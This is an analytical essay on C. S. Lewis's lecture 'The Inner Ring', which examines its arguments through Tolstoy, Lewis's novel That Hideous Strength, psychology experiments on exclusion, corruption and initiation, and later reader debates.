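# C. S. Lewis's "The Inner Ring" and the pull of exclusive circles

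## What Lewis meant by an Inner Ring

"The Inner Ring" is a lecture that the scholar and novelist C. S. Lewis gave at King's College London in December 1944. It is about the unofficial circles that form inside schools, professions and workplaces, which Lewis called Inner Rings, and the wish to belong to them. He told his audience that this wish is a main motive of human life, that it draws ordinary people into wrongdoing, and that getting in does not satisfy it. People have since used the term in arguments about later institutions, including the companies that build advanced AI.

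Lewis was 46 when he gave the lecture and taught English literature at Oxford, where he held a tutorial fellowship from 1925 to 1954 (Magdalen College, 2013). The wider public knew him as a Christian writer. He had published *The Screwtape Letters* (1942), in which a senior devil writes to a junior tempter, and between 1941 and 1944 he gave four series of radio talks for the BBC. He later revised the talks into the book *Mere Christianity*, according to Magdalen College's *C.S. Lewis*, an exhibition on his Oxford years. Some reprints of the lecture give him a more senior title. One online copy, Lewis's *The Inner Ring* (1944), introduces him as a professor at Cambridge, a post he took up ten years after the lecture.

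Lewis gave *The Inner Ring* as the 1944 oration at a student festival, King's College London's Commemoration Week. *The Complete Works of C. S. Lewis in Chronological Order*, a bibliography, dates it to 14 December. The week normally closed the autumn term with plays, a dance, a debate, a chapel service and an oration in the Great Hall. It belonged to the Union Society, the students' own body, which King's also opened to staff. The day after the oration, according to King's College London Archives' *Social Programmes*, the students debated whether civilisation is "no more than a change from woad to waistcoats".

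Lewis first published the text five years later, as the last of five pieces in *Transposition and other Addresses* (1949). He said in the preface that he had made only a few verbal corrections to any of them. Lewisiana's bibliography, *C. S. Lewis's essays, short stories and other short prose writings*, lists further printings in 1962, 1965 and 1980.

Lewis spoke while the war was still on, and the students might have expected him to discuss the coming peace. He declined to talk about current affairs and gave old-fashioned moral advice instead. Christian tradition names three sources of temptation: the World, the Flesh and the Devil. Lewis left the Devil alone, joking that the public already associated him with the Devil closely enough, and supposed that his audience knew as much about the Flesh as he did. His subject was the World, meaning the ordinary business of getting on among other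 people.

### Two systems in one army

The lecture opens with a few lines from a chapter of Tolstoy's *War and Peace* set during the 1805 campaign against Napoleon. Boris Drubetskoy, a young Guards lieutenant, goes to army headquarters in search of a post as adjutant to somebody important. He finds his acquaintance Prince Andrew Bolkonsky, a captain on the commander-in-chief's staff, listening with open contempt to an elderly general who is trying to make a report. Andrew tells the general to wait, ignores him when he follows and begs for a hearing, and turns to Boris with a cheerful smile.

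A general outranks a captain under the army's regulations, and a captain outranks a lieutenant. Boris has just watched a general wait while a captain chats with a lieutenant for his own pleasure. He concludes that the army has a second order of rank that counts for more than the printed one, and he resolves to live by it. The translation that Lewis read out calls this second order the "unwritten system", and Lewis adopted the phrase. He meant the real order of influence, which isn't recorded in any book, unlike the written system, which anybody can look up in a little red book.

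Lewis stopped reading there, but the rest of the chapter also suits his theme. Andrew mentions Weyrother and the "dispositions", and Boris smiles as if he understood, though he has never heard of either. Andrew then tells him that the commander-in-chief and his staff no longer have any influence, because power has moved to the circle around the Emperor. He takes Boris there to find a patron. Outside the Emperor's door they meet a minister who stares at Andrew and expects him to bow or get out of the way. Andrew, who had kept a general waiting, is on the edge of this further circle and ranks rather low in it. Boris gets no post and remains with a regiment until the battle of Austerlitz.

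An Inner Ring is the group of people who count as insiders under the unwritten system. Lewis uses "Inner Ring" and "unwritten system" almost interchangeably, and he describes the Ring mostly by saying how people come to notice it.

An Inner Ring has no formal admission. A person gradually discovers that it exists and that he is outside it, and later, perhaps, that he is inside. A secret society, by contrast, has officers and rules, which newcomers learn about once they have joined. People also leave a ring without any announcement. Some think they still belong after the others have dropped them, and some think they belong before they have been let in. Lewis remarks that both mistakes greatly amuse the people who really are inside.

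Membership also shifts. A colonel always outranks a captain, but an officer who returns to his headquarters after six weeks away may find the unwritten order quite different. Even on a given day, several people will be on the borderline between inside and outside.

Members share slang, nicknames and a habit of talking in allusions instead of passwords. These develop without anyone designing them as a test, though they work as one. Boris tries to pass it when he smiles knowingly at the name of Weyrother.

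A ring has no fixed name, and Lewis's only certain rule is that insiders and outsiders call it different things. Insiders may list themselves ("You and Tony and me"), say "we", or, when they suddenly need more people on their side, talk of all the sensible people in the place. Outsiders who have given up hope of joining say "That gang" or "So-and-so and his set". Those who still hope to get in tend not to call it anything. Discussing it with other outsiders would make them feel like outsiders, and mentioning it to an insider who might help them would be madness. If Lewis is right, the people who care most about a ring are the least likely to speak of it, and somebody who asked around an office about one would mostly hear from people who no longer cared about it or never had.

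Finally, a ring can have another ring inside it. Lewis reminds the students of school, where a boy finds a ring in his house (the group of pupils he lives among) in his first term. By the end of his second year he has got near it, and he learns that it contains a more exclusive one. That inner ring may be only the fringe of a ring for the whole school, which may be almost in touch with a ring among the masters. Lewis compares this to going through the skins of an onion. He supposes that there are several rings in the hall, and he promises the students that they will find more in whatever hospital, diocese, business or college they go on to.

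Near the end of the lecture, Lewis narrows the definition. He says that a "genuine" Inner Ring exists for the sake of exclusion, whereas a few people who meet to do a piece of work leave others out only because there isn't enough work for more. On that stricter reading, colleagues who confer in private because they have something to settle are not a ring in the full sense, although they fit his earlier description. He does not point out the change. It matters because the rings he defends as innocent are rings in the broad sense, unofficial circles with influence. The pure form, which would have no point without outsiders, is harder to call innocent.

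### The ring and the wish to be in it

Lewis thinks every organisation will have Inner Rings, and he does not condemn them. Some discussions have to be confidential, and people who work together become friends, which he considers good in itself. The official ranks also never quite match the way the work gets done. They might if the wisest and most energetic people always held the highest posts, but some senior people contribute little and some junior people matter far more than their rank suggests, so a second order of influence inevitably forms around those who are actually useful. He calls this second system necessary, but perhaps not an evil.

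In the 1949 text, Lewis says friendship between colleagues is "not only not a bad thing" but a good one. The online copy that places him at Cambridge omits the second "not", which makes the sentence nonsensical in a passage where he is being fair to rings.

Lewis condemns the desire to be inside the ring: the longing to enter, the anguish at being left out, and the particular pleasure of having got in. He argues that a desire can be harmful even when its object is harmless, and illustrates this with Byron's joke about how sweet it is when some old lady dies unexpectedly and leaves a legacy. The painless death of an aged relative is not an evil, but an heir who earnestly wishes for it has something wrong with him, and the law forbids even gentle attempts to hasten it. Likewise, wanting to be in a ring can be wrong even if the ring itself is harmless.

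The example shows that wanting a harmless thing is not always harmless. It does not show that wanting to be inside a ring is harmful, since the heir is wishing for somebody's death and the would-be insider only wants to be asked to join. But Lewis then asks the students, while politely disclaiming any right to ask, whether they have dropped friends they really loved to court people who seemed more important, enjoyed the loneliness of those still outside, or talked to fellow members in front of outsiders just to be envied. These cases are closer to the heir's because the insider's pleasure hurts other people. Whether the desire usually takes such forms is a separate question. Lewis goes on to give two other arguments against the desire, that membership brings small invitations to bend the rules and that getting in is disappointing.

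### Not snobbery, and not quite ambition

Lewis says that snobbery, the craving to get into fashionable Society that everyone knew from Victorian novels, is only one form of the desire to be inside a ring, because Society is one ring among a hundred. A man who laughs at satires on snobs may still be consumed by the wish to join some circle of artists or communists. A duchess's invitation to large rooms and champagne would be no comfort to him, because he wants to be in a smoky little attic, one of four or five people huddled round the stove who know that they are "the people who know". The strength of this wish may even be what makes him immune to high society.

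The desire can also look like a burden. People complain, to their wives and to themselves, about staying late for important extra work because only they and two or three others still understand how the place runs. Lewis does not quite believe them. He grants that it is a bore when a colleague whispers that you must join a committee, and tiring to lose your Saturday afternoons, but he thinks people would find it much worse to be left out and have those afternoons free because they don't matter.

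This is his best case for treating the desire as a separate motive, because here a person loses leisure and is secretly pleased about it. Ambition and greed are harder to separate from the desire, since belonging to a ring brings real advantages. Lewis lists power, money, freedom to break rules, and escape from routine duties, but he claims that these would not satisfy us without "the delicious sense of secret intimacy". In his example, it is convenient to have no fear of an official reprimand because the superior is old Percy, a fellow member. But people value that convenience partly because it proves their intimacy with him. The paragraph containing this argument is missing from the online copy with the Cambridge title, so readers of that version alone may well take the lecture for an attack on careerism.

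Tolstoy's scene is excellent evidence that an unwritten system exists, but weaker evidence that people want to be inside it for its own sake, because Boris has two motives. He has an economic motive, since he has no rich father, has to make a career with his brains, and wants a particular job. He also longs to belong to the "higher world" he sees at headquarters, and being near the centre of power excites him. Most people presumably have both motives too.

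Lewis supposes that Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, would call the desire to be inside a ring a disguise for the sexual impulse. He wonders whether the reverse is sometimes true. Where promiscuity is the fashion, the chaste are outsiders who do not know what others know, and some of them may give up their virginity mainly to stop being left out. He thinks a great many people first smoked or got drunk for a similar reason. He gives no cases to support these suggestions.

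Lewis calls the desire to be inside "one of the great permanent mainsprings of human action" and says it is a dominant element in everyone's life at some periods, and in many people's lives from infancy to extreme old age. He thinks money, sex and even ambition cannot fully explain human behaviour without it, though he does not claim that it explains everything. A person governed by this desire is an "inner ringer", in his phrase, whether they pine outside a ring for thirty years or pass from one ring to the next. He warns the students that they will become one kind or the other unless they make a continuous effort not to.

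Lewis relies on his listeners' recognition as evidence. He describes the ring and hopes they will know it from their own schooldays. He then appeals to their experience of the desire, asking whether the wish to be on the right side of the line has ever led them to anything they can look back on with satisfaction in the small hours of a wakeful night. Most people who have been to school can confirm that rings exist, but recognition is weaker evidence for the strength of the desire. Lewis has also said that the desire conceals itself, so a student who searched his memory and found little of it could hardly count as evidence against him. Listeners who do recognize the desire show that it is common, but not that it outweighs other motives, and students may recognize it more readily than most because they are at an age when people worry about being included.

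Suppose a museum has an acquisitions committee with seven members, a chair, and minutes that anyone on the staff can read. Two of the seven have lunch most Wednesdays with the director's assistant and the conservator, who has no seat on the committee. By the time the committee meets, these four have usually settled which picture the museum will try to buy, though nobody appointed them to do so. They call one of the donors "the Admiral", and Ruth, the newest member of the committee, needed three months to work out whom they meant. Lewis would not object to any of this so far, since somebody has to talk frankly about prices before a meeting, the conservator knows more about paintings than the chair does, and the four like each other. If Ruth wants to come to lunch because she has doubts about where a painting came from, an email from the conservator would do just as well, and once she had it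 she would stop thinking about the lunches. But suppose she gets the email and still minds being left out. She then has the desire to be inside, whether or not anyone ever invites her. She starts saying "the Admiral" in front of people who will not understand, and she stops having lunch with an old friend in the education department in case this is the week that somebody asks her to join the four.

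## How the wish to belong leads to wrongdoing

So far, Ruth has only neglected a friend. Lewis's first reason for resisting the desire to be inside is that people who live by it go on to do much worse. He told the students that, by the law of averages, at least two or three of them would become something very like scoundrels before they died, and he described how he expected it to happen.

Lewis thought that in nine cases out of ten, the temptation to do wrong would come as a hint rather than as a threat or bribe from someone obviously wicked. Someone you have recently got to know, and hope to know better, will drop it between two jokes over a drink or a cup of coffee. It will be about something slightly outside the rules that the public would never understand and that outsiders in your own profession tend to make a fuss about, but that "we always do". At the museum, the conservator might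 mention to Ruth that they don't usually trouble the full committee with a gap in the record of who owned a picture in the 1930s.

Lewis says the newcomer goes along with the request because he cannot bear to see the other man's friendly face turn cold and to know that he has failed the test for the ring, not because he wants gain or ease. Next week the request will be a little further from the rules, and next year further still, all in the jolliest spirit. The man may end up in prison, or with millions and a peerage, giving the prizes at his old school. Lewis calls him a scoundrel either way, and concludes that the wish to belong, more than any other passion, leads people who are not yet very bad to do very bad things.

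The argument also assumes, without Lewis saying so, that the ring routinely does something improper. Dread of rejection pushes a newcomer towards whatever the members expect. If the four at lunch were scrupulous about where paintings came from, the same dread would make Ruth scrupulous too.

### Mark Studdock's night's work

Lewis had already turned this argument into a story before he gave the lecture. He finished his novel *That Hideous Strength* on Christmas Eve 1943, according to *C.S. Lewis’ “That Hideous Strength”* (Birzer, 2019), though it came out in 1945, eight months after the lecture. The novel is a fantasy about devilry, and Lewis wanted to show the outer edge of that devilry touching a respectable profession. He explains in the preface that he chose his own profession because he knew it best, not because he thought college fellows especially corruptible.

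Mark Studdock is a young sociologist at Bracton College, in the small university town of Edgestow. He has recently got into the Progressive Element, the faction that runs the college, which he used to call "Curry and his gang". When Curry, the sub-warden, says "we" to him, Mark is intensely pleased but careful not to show it. Curry mentions somebody called Dick. Mark has no idea who this is and hides this by suggesting an obscure colleague in a faintly ironical tone, much as Boris smiled to hide that he didn't know the name of Weyrother.

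That day the faction gets the college to sell an ancient wood to the N.I.C.E., the National Institute of Co-ordinated Experiments, a vast new state research body. Most of the fellows arrive without knowing that the wood is for sale, because the agenda says only "Sale of College land". The faction spends the morning on the high cost of a new wall and the low pay of the junior fellows, and by six o'clock the sale looks like the answer to the college's problems. When a frail old clergyman, Canon Jewel, tries to object, Lord Feverstone humiliates him. Mark is disgusted and says at dinner that he was sorry for Jewel, but he also half senses that showing a little independence will raise his standing in the faction. Later, alone with Mark, Feverstone laughs loudly at Curry and the college bursar, and Mark finds himself laughing too at men he revered that morning. Feverstone then invites him to join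 the Institute.

At the Institute's headquarters, Belbury, nobody will tell Mark what his job is. He spends eight hours on a report that a colleague then passes off as a spare-time hobby. Miss Hardcastle, who runs the Institute's private police, offers him some "real work", writing newspaper articles to rehabilitate a scientist guillotined for poisoning his wife. Mark protests that he is not a journalist, and would want to be an honest one if he were. Her manner turns cold. Lewis writes that the honest man in Mark quailed, while a "far stronger self", anxious at all costs not to be among the outsiders, leaped up in alarm. Within days he has accepted a probationary post and is writing the articles.

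Mark's reward is admission to the library, which is nominally open to everyone but in practice kept for the people who matter. The first time he ventures in alone, they all turn to him with welcoming faces, and Feverstone asks how quickly he can write two leading articles. Laughing, they explain that the Institute has been stirring up the disturbances in Edgestow. It plans a serious riot within forty-eight hours so that the Government will declare an emergency and give it the powers it wants there. The newspapers need the story before the riot happens. Mark makes a joke of his surprise and goes upstairs to write the articles.

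Lewis comments that this is the first request Mark clearly knows to be criminal, yet Mark almost fails to notice the moment he consents. Lewis blames the intimate laughter of fellow professionals, which he considers the strongest earthly power for making men do very bad things "before they are yet, individually, very bad men". He ends the first argument of the lecture in nearly the same words, but there he blames the passion for the Inner Ring.

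By four in the morning Mark is rather pleased with himself. In one article, for a respectable paper, he regrets the riot and praises the Institute's police. In the other, for a popular paper, he writes that somebody ENGINEERED it, which is true. He tells himself that he is writing with his tongue in his cheek, that somebody else would do it if he didn't, and that it will make a good story one day, when he is old and probably a peer.

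The scene in the library follows the lecture closely, down to the drinks and the jokes. But threats and money also play a part in Mark's fall, although Lewis told the students that obvious threats and bribes would almost certainly not appear. Miss Hardcastle hints quite openly at what might happen to Mark if he leaves and talks, and the one man known to have left has been beaten to death. Mark's marriage also costs more than he expected, and his college salary now looks poor to him. Because Lewis invented Mark, the novel shows clearly how the wish to belong can lead to wrongdoing, but it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

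### Cheating for a group that might drop you

Psychologists have come fairly close to testing the claim about motive. In *Unethical for the Sake of the Group*, Thau, Derfler-Rozin and colleagues (2015) asked whether people who fear that a group will exclude them break rules on its behalf. They began by surveying 228 full-time US workers twice, about three weeks apart. In the first survey, workers reported how likely they thought their workgroup was to ignore them or not invite them to lunch, and how much they valued closeness to others. In the second, they reported how often they had done things like withhold information from another workgroup or bad-mouth it to benefit their own.

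On the researchers' five-point scales, each extra point of perceived risk was associated with about a tenth of a point more of this behaviour. The increase was 0.18 points among people with a high need for inclusion and close to zero among those with a low need. These effects are small and based on people's reports of their own misconduct, and a survey cannot establish that the fear caused the misconduct.

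Thau and colleagues ran an experiment with 100 paid volunteers, leaving out four who knew each other. The volunteers sat in groups of four and talked about their personal lives for fifteen minutes. They then learned that only three members of each group could take part in a final group task, and saw the result of a preliminary vote, which the researchers had rigged. Some read that only one of the others had voted to include them, and the rest read that all three had. Before the final vote, each person had three minutes to solve ten anagrams in competition with someone from a rival group. The researchers had changed a letter in every anagram to make it unsolvable, so anyone who reported solving any was almost certainly lying.

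For half of the volunteers, a win paid £2 to each of the other members of their group but nothing to the volunteer. Those at risk of exclusion claimed 2.58 false solutions on average, against 1.08 for those who felt safe, a gap of about 0.65 standard deviations. For the other half, a win paid £2 to the volunteer alone, and the risk of exclusion made no reliable difference (1.04 false solutions against 1.38). When the money went to the group, the effect again depended on need for inclusion. The threat of exclusion added about two and a half false solutions among people with a high need and none among people with a low one.

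This is good evidence that fear of rejection can make people dishonest even when they have no prospect of money, and that it does so mainly in people who care a lot about belonging. The effect sizes are rough, because each condition had about 24 people. The experiment also differs from the situation Lewis described, because the volunteers were trying to look useful and nobody suggested that they cheat. Thau and colleagues assume that a group often doesn't know how a member got such good results, whereas Lewis's newcomer joins in breaking a rule because the insiders have just told him that they break it too. Mark is both joining in and trying to look useful, since the people in the library need somebody who can write.

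Lewis says little about what happens to people who refuse a hint to join in wrongdoing and lose their place in the circle. Kouchaki and Wareham (2015), in *Excluded and Behaving Unethically*, found that people who had been excluded were more likely to behave unethically to make money. Exclusion had this effect through physical arousal, which the researchers measured by changes in the skin's electrical conductance. If that result carries over to working life, people who are shut out of a circle are also tempted to do wrong, for a more selfish reason than wanting to belong.

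### One step at a time, or all at once

Lewis expected misconduct to grow by small steps, but experiments disagree on whether it does. In *The Slippery Slope*, Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015) attribute the growth to moral disengagement, the process by which people talk themselves out of their own standards. They argue that a small offence is easier to excuse than a large one, so people who move gradually find an excuse at each stage. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* reports that people in their four experiments were more likely to cheat when the stakes were small and the misdeeds easier to rationalise.

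The Association for Psychological Science reports that in one experiment the team also prevented cheating by getting people to think about risks and bad outcomes just before they had the chance to cheat. Lewis was trying to do something similar with the students, though his warning would often have had to last for years.

Köbis and three colleagues at VU Amsterdam reached the opposite conclusion about bribery. Jacobs reports in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First* that they ran four experiments, the first with 86 students. The players bid against each other and could bribe a public official to favour them. According to Jewish Business News, they could do this gradually or abruptly. On the gradual route, a player could invite the official to a banquet, which secured an advantage in a quarter of the later rounds, and then pay for a holiday, which secured it in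 all of them. On the abrupt route, the player could buy the full advantage at once for the same total cost. Players were much more likely to commit the serious bribery when they could do it in a single act. Köbis told the Association for Psychological Science, in *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*, that this was surprising, and suggested that one large act may tempt people more than a series of smaller ones.

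People who have lived through scandals tend to describe getting into wrongdoing by small steps. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, quotes Cynthia Cooper, who exposed a huge financial fraud, as writing that people don't wake up one day and decide to start a life of crime. It also quotes an executive from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed after an accounting scandal, who recalled that the wrongdoing smelled bad the first time but not the second. Corruption can become normal across a whole organisation in much the same way. People start to judge an act by what everyone did last month instead of by the rules. Nobody has to defend it, and senior people may prefer not to ask. Thau and colleagues give the example of Enron's chief executive, Jeff Skilling, who in their account did not want to know exactly how his finance chief was getting bad assets off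 the balance sheet.

Such testimony is biased toward offences that grew, because an accountant who fudges one small number and then stops will never appear in a history of fraud. It shows that misconduct can escalate, but not how often a small offence leads to a large one.

Lewis's argument holds even if people do not always slide into wrongdoing gradually. In one conversation in *That Hideous Strength*, Mark goes from writing slanted articles to reporting a riot that has not yet happened, and he agrees because of who is asking. If the finding by Köbis and colleagues applies beyond bribery games, Lewis should have warned the students that the first thing they are asked to do may be the worst.

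### The salary and the peerage

A more suspicious reader will attribute Mark's conduct to his salary. Rings control jobs and promotions, and what Lewis calls dread of the cold outer world may often be an ordinary fear of losing one's income. Lewis answers this when he distinguishes the wish to belong from ambition, arguing that power and money would not satisfy us without the sense of secret intimacy. But that doesn't show what motivates people, because a man can cheat for a promotion and then find that he doesn't enjoy it. Lewis also concedes in the same passage that we hope for tangible profits from every ring we enter, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the newcomer gives in "simply" because he cannot bear to be shut out.

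The anagram experiment supports Lewis's claim better than his own arguments do, because volunteers told more lies to stay in a group even when only the other members could collect the money. But they had known each other for only a quarter of an hour, and the prize was £2. The experiment doesn't show whether fear of exclusion still matters much when a mortgage and a career are also at stake. Volunteers, including those whose place in the group looked secure, also told some lies to win £2 for themselves.

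Outside the laboratory, the wish to belong and self-interest usually lead to the same act. Thau and colleagues mention a New York narcotics detective, Stephen Anderson, who reportedly framed innocent people so that fellow officers could raise their arrest figures and keep their jobs. He may have wanted his colleagues' approval, or his own job may have depended on the same figures. Lewis based his claim that the wish to belong is decisive in nine cases out of ten on his own observation.

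### When the ring is honest

The unstated premise that the ring routinely does something improper is open to a different objection, because groups also punish cheats. *The Dark(er) Side of Ostracizing Wrongdoers*, a later study of teams in organisations, notes that researchers in many disciplines regard ostracism as a way of keeping people cooperative and deterring them from breaking norms. On that view, the terror of being left outside does a great deal of good. The study also warns that ostracism may backfire in teams, because a person who is shut out may behave still worse, and colleagues may then shut him out further.

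People who feel at risk of exclusion can also respond decently. Other research by Thau and Derfler-Rozin found that some of them try to build trust and talk more to their colleagues, according to an interview in Chief Learning Officer's *How Exclusion Can Lead to a Company’s Downfall*. Marie Mitchell, a co-author of the anagram study, says in the University of Georgia's *Study details what happens when employees feel excluded* that employees at risk of exclusion are far more likely to behave well if they expect the whole workgroup to be held accountable for their actions. Cheating would then no longer help the group, so employees who want to be valued have a reason to avoid it.

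The desire to belong, then, seems to make people more like the ring they want to join, for better or worse. Lewis could accept much of this and still call the desire dangerous, because a person who is honest only to please honest friends may stop when the friends change. But he gives no evidence that most rings have bad habits, beyond his appeal to the law of averages. If the conservator is strict about the history of paintings, Ruth's longing to come to lunch will probably make her a more careful committee member, though that may change when the conservator retires.

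## Why getting in does not satisfy, and what to seek instead

Lewis's second reason for resisting the desire to get into a ring applies even to people in no danger of becoming scoundrels. A ring whose members behave well would still disappoint anyone who joined only to be inside it.

In Greek myth, the Danaids spend eternity trying to fill sieves with water. Lewis uses their punishment as a symbol of every vice, because he thinks a perverse desire always seeks something nobody can have. He argues that a circle seems magical from outside but loses its appeal once you are in it. After the novelty wears off, its members are no more interesting than your old friends, since you didn't choose them for their kindness or humor. You then want to leave for another ring, as Mark Studdock does within a single day when he drops Curry for Feverstone. Lewis, who earlier compares rings within rings to the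 skins of an onion, adds that anyone who succeeds in peeling an onion has nothing left.

Lewis's argument that getting in does not satisfy applies only to people who want nothing except to be in. He acknowledges this when he says that someone who joins a musical society because he likes music may end up playing in a quartet and enjoying it. But most people want several things from a ring, and Lewis concedes that they also hope for money and power. For them, the argument implies only that the pleasure of being in will fade, not that they will regret joining. If Boris had got his post at headquarters, he would still have had it after the excitement wore off.

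Lewis also says that insiders make it hard for the next person to get in, because there would be no fun without outsiders. But if insiders are still having fun, getting in has given them something that lasts. Lewis could answer that this pleasure depends on always having new people to shut out and never becomes contentment, but he doesn't make that argument.

### What people think of a group they have suffered to join

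The best-known experiment on the subject seems to count against Lewis. In *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959), Aronson and Mills recruited 63 college women for what they described as group discussions on the psychology of sex, and randomly assigned them to three conditions. One third joined without a test. Another third first read five mildly sexual words, such as "virgin", aloud to the experimenter. The rest read aloud twelve obscene words and two explicit passages from novels while he watched for blushes and hesitation, supposedly to judge whether they could cope with the discussions. He then told everyone tested that they had passed.

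Each woman put on headphones to listen to the group she had just joined, but she actually heard a recording that Aronson and Mills had made as boring as they could. In it, three students talked haltingly about the sexual behaviour of lower animals, contradicted themselves and left sentences unfinished. The women then rated the discussion and the speakers on 17 scales from 0 to 15. The average rating was 9.8 among those who had faced no test, 10.1 after the mild test and 11.5 after the harsh one. The harsh test's effect was statistically significant, although each condition had only 21 women.

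Aronson and Mills explained the result by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. A woman who has embarrassed herself to join a group does not want to conclude that the group is worthless, so she finds merits in it. If the same thing happens in Inner Rings, people who gave up or endured a lot to enter one may never notice the disappointment that Lewis predicted. A man who dropped his old friends to get in has a strong reason to find the new ones fascinating. This would hardly make the ring more worth joining, and it would make him slower to leave.

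Later experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a severe initiation makes people like a group more. The British Psychological Society's *The initiation ceremony experiments* (2015) describes a 1966 replication in which Gerard and Mathewson used electric shocks instead of obscene words. Stronger shocks led people to think better of a dull discussion about cheating at college, but only if they believed the shocks were a test for joining the club. Kamau (2013), in *What does being initiated severely into a group do?*, tested 70 people and found that a severe initiation did not make them identify with the group more than a mild one did. The British Psychological Society's article criticises Kamau's study for using subtraction problems as the ordeal, because few people would need to justify these to themselves afterwards.

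Studies of real initiations give the theory less support. *Affiliation During Naturalistic Severe and Mild Initiations* (Lodewijkx and Syroit, 2001) compared newcomers to two Dutch student organisations. One took about two hundred women to a campsite for a week, banned watches and clocks, and made them dig ditches on little food and sleep and stand through roll-calls of up to four hours. The other ran a gentler programme for 47 men and women. Shortly before formal admission, two samples from the harsh organisation rated their liking for the group at 3.96 and 4.16 out of 5, and newcomers to the mild one rated theirs at 4.12. The comparison is rough because the organisations differed in size and politics. Across both, gloomy newcomers liked the group less, and those who had chatted and joked with other newcomers liked it more.

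Cimino and Thomas (2022), in *Does hazing actually increase group solidarity?*, followed six sets of recruits through a months-long induction into an American fraternity. The recruits completed five surveys that measured solidarity in seven ways, according to Kent State University's *Groundbreaking Study of Fraternity Hazing Co-Authored by Kent State Researcher*. The recruits grew closer to one another and to the chapter, but the harsh parts of the induction contributed little. Cimino told The Daily Texan, in *Study finds hazing may not strengthen group solidarity in fraternities* (2022), that severity had a slight positive relationship with solidarity, but that this was "dwarfed" by how much fun the recruits were having.

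These field results fit Lewis's example of the musical society, since people seem to like a group when they enjoy the company. They fit less well with his claim that admission itself makes a circle lose its magic, because in both countries newcomers grew fonder of the group as they got further in. But fraternities admit people formally, unlike Inner Rings, and the studies lasted weeks. Lewis predicted that the entrant would get bored and look for the next ring, and testing that would mean following people for years.

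### Good work and friendship

Lewis offers the students two alternatives to seeking inner rings, one for working hours and one for spare time. At work, they should make the work itself their aim. Lewis says they will then find themselves "all unawares" inside the only circle in their profession that really matters, the sound craftsmen, who do the job well and recognise others who do. This is not the same group as the important people or the people in the know. It will not shape the profession's policy or defend its interests against the public, but it does what the profession exists to do, and in the long run it earns whatever respect the profession deserves.

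Lewis advises his listeners to spend their spare time with people they like. Four or five friends who meet to do things they enjoy would look exactly like an Inner Ring to an outsider. Lewis thinks that friendship causes perhaps half of all the happiness in the world, and that people who pursue Inner Rings can never have it.

Both circles leave people out only by accident, perhaps because the room holds only so many players, whereas a genuine Inner Ring does it on purpose. This difference gives Lewis a test. The four people who have lunch together at the museum pass if they would happily make room for a fifth who knew about prices, and fail if a fifth would spoil the lunch simply by making it less exclusive.

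Sixteen years later, in *The Four Loves* (1960), Lewis warned that a group can start on the right side of this distinction and end up on the wrong one. Friends have to ignore some outside opinion, as stamp collectors rightly ignore the millions who think stamps are silly. But people who get used to this may come to ignore outsiders about everything, and then to look down on them. Lewis recalled asking two young clergymen a theological question. They glanced at each other and laughed. They were nice about it, which he took as a sign of how secure they felt in their superiority.

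In the worst case, friends who used to talk about God or poetry start to admit recruits who care about neither but seem to be "sound men", and the circle turns to manipulating committees and capturing jobs. In the lecture, Lewis had used "sound" for the people he admired. He concluded that friendship cannot keep itself free of this pride without God's help, so his remedy is no use to a reader who does not share his faith, though the warning still applies.

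### Everybody thinks they select for competence

The test is also hard to apply from the inside, as readers pointed out when the AI researcher Katja Grace recommended the lecture on LessWrong, a forum about how to reason better. Grace thought that Lewis, besides giving reasons, cleverly reversed the usual view of insiders as sophisticated and outsiders as naive. He describes insiders who have followed an urge without examining it, and outsiders who have seen what is going on and decided against it.

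One reader objected that Lewis's advice to concentrate on the work still appeals to the wish to be cool. Someone who follows it in order to be above status-seeking may do the same harm as any other status-seeker. Lewis runs this risk when he tells students about the only circle that really matters, since some of them will have left wanting to join it.

Others asked whether the desire to get in was bad at all. One said that winning one of a limited number of places is good for the winner, and that Lewis's reasons for expecting unhappiness seemed to come from theory rather than experience. Another answered that most people would do better to look for activities in which everyone can gain.

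In the most useful exchange, a reader asked how to tell a ring from a group of sound craftsmen, since both are informal circles of people who respect one another. Even if craftsmen judge competence correctly and ring members judge it badly, a newcomer dazzled by either group will think its members competent. A second reader replied with Lewis's own test, which is whether a group exists mainly to exclude people or excludes them only by accident, and said that it had held up in practice. This reader had found groups of the first kind corrupting even when they judged competence well, while groups of the second kind that judged it badly had different faults.

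A third reader offered American special forces units such as Delta Force as a counterexample. They reject about nine in ten of the soldiers who attempt selection, and those who get through work together with unusually little regard for rank. The severe selection seems to make this informality possible, because everyone has already shown what they can do. The example weakens Lewis's argument less than it appears to, since he allows a group to turn people away when they "can't in fact do it". But it shows that his room with too few chairs was an easy example. The first reader pointed out that every ring probably believes it selects for competence.

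Somebody then suggested a rule from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had disagreed about expert intuition but came to agree that it deserves trust only where experts get good feedback on their judgements. A quartet hears a wrong note at once, so its members' opinion of a new violinist deserves a good deal of trust. The museum's committee may not learn for thirty years that a picture was stolen, and until then its members can go on thinking each other excellent judges. The reader who had started the exchange called the rule's implications for their own line of work disturbing. The rule is a good one for deciding whose praise to believe, but it doesn't settle whether a group is an Inner Ring, because people with excellent feedback can still enjoy shutting others out.

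The literary scholar Alan Jacobs proposed a test that is easier to carry out. In *How to Think* (2017), Crisis Magazine reports, he advises readers to notice what happens when everybody in their circle is denouncing something. If you have to join in or lose your standing, you belong to an Inner Ring and not to a community. Anyone can try this by keeping quiet for a week. However, the test measures pressure to conform, not exclusion for its own sake. The four at lunch might let Ruth disagree about anything and still enjoy that the rest of the staff aren't there.

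### Does good work get noticed?

Lewis promises both that good work will be satisfying in itself and that recognition will follow, as another reader on LessWrong observed. One objection to the second promise is that an Inner Ring listing the world's five best programmers will have to include somebody so good that everyone knows the name, but will fill the other four places with its friends, so the second-best programmer gets nothing. On this view, people outside the ring can earn recognition by work alone, but they have to be about twice as good.

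Crisis Magazine sides with Lewis and cites the psychologist Adam Grant, who argued that people build better professional networks by doing outstanding work first. Grant drew on the sociologist Robert Merton's "Matthew effect", the tendency for people with a record of achievement to accumulate advantages. But Merton's best-known examples were eminent scientists who got more credit than unknown ones for similar work, which is much like the complaint about the programmers.

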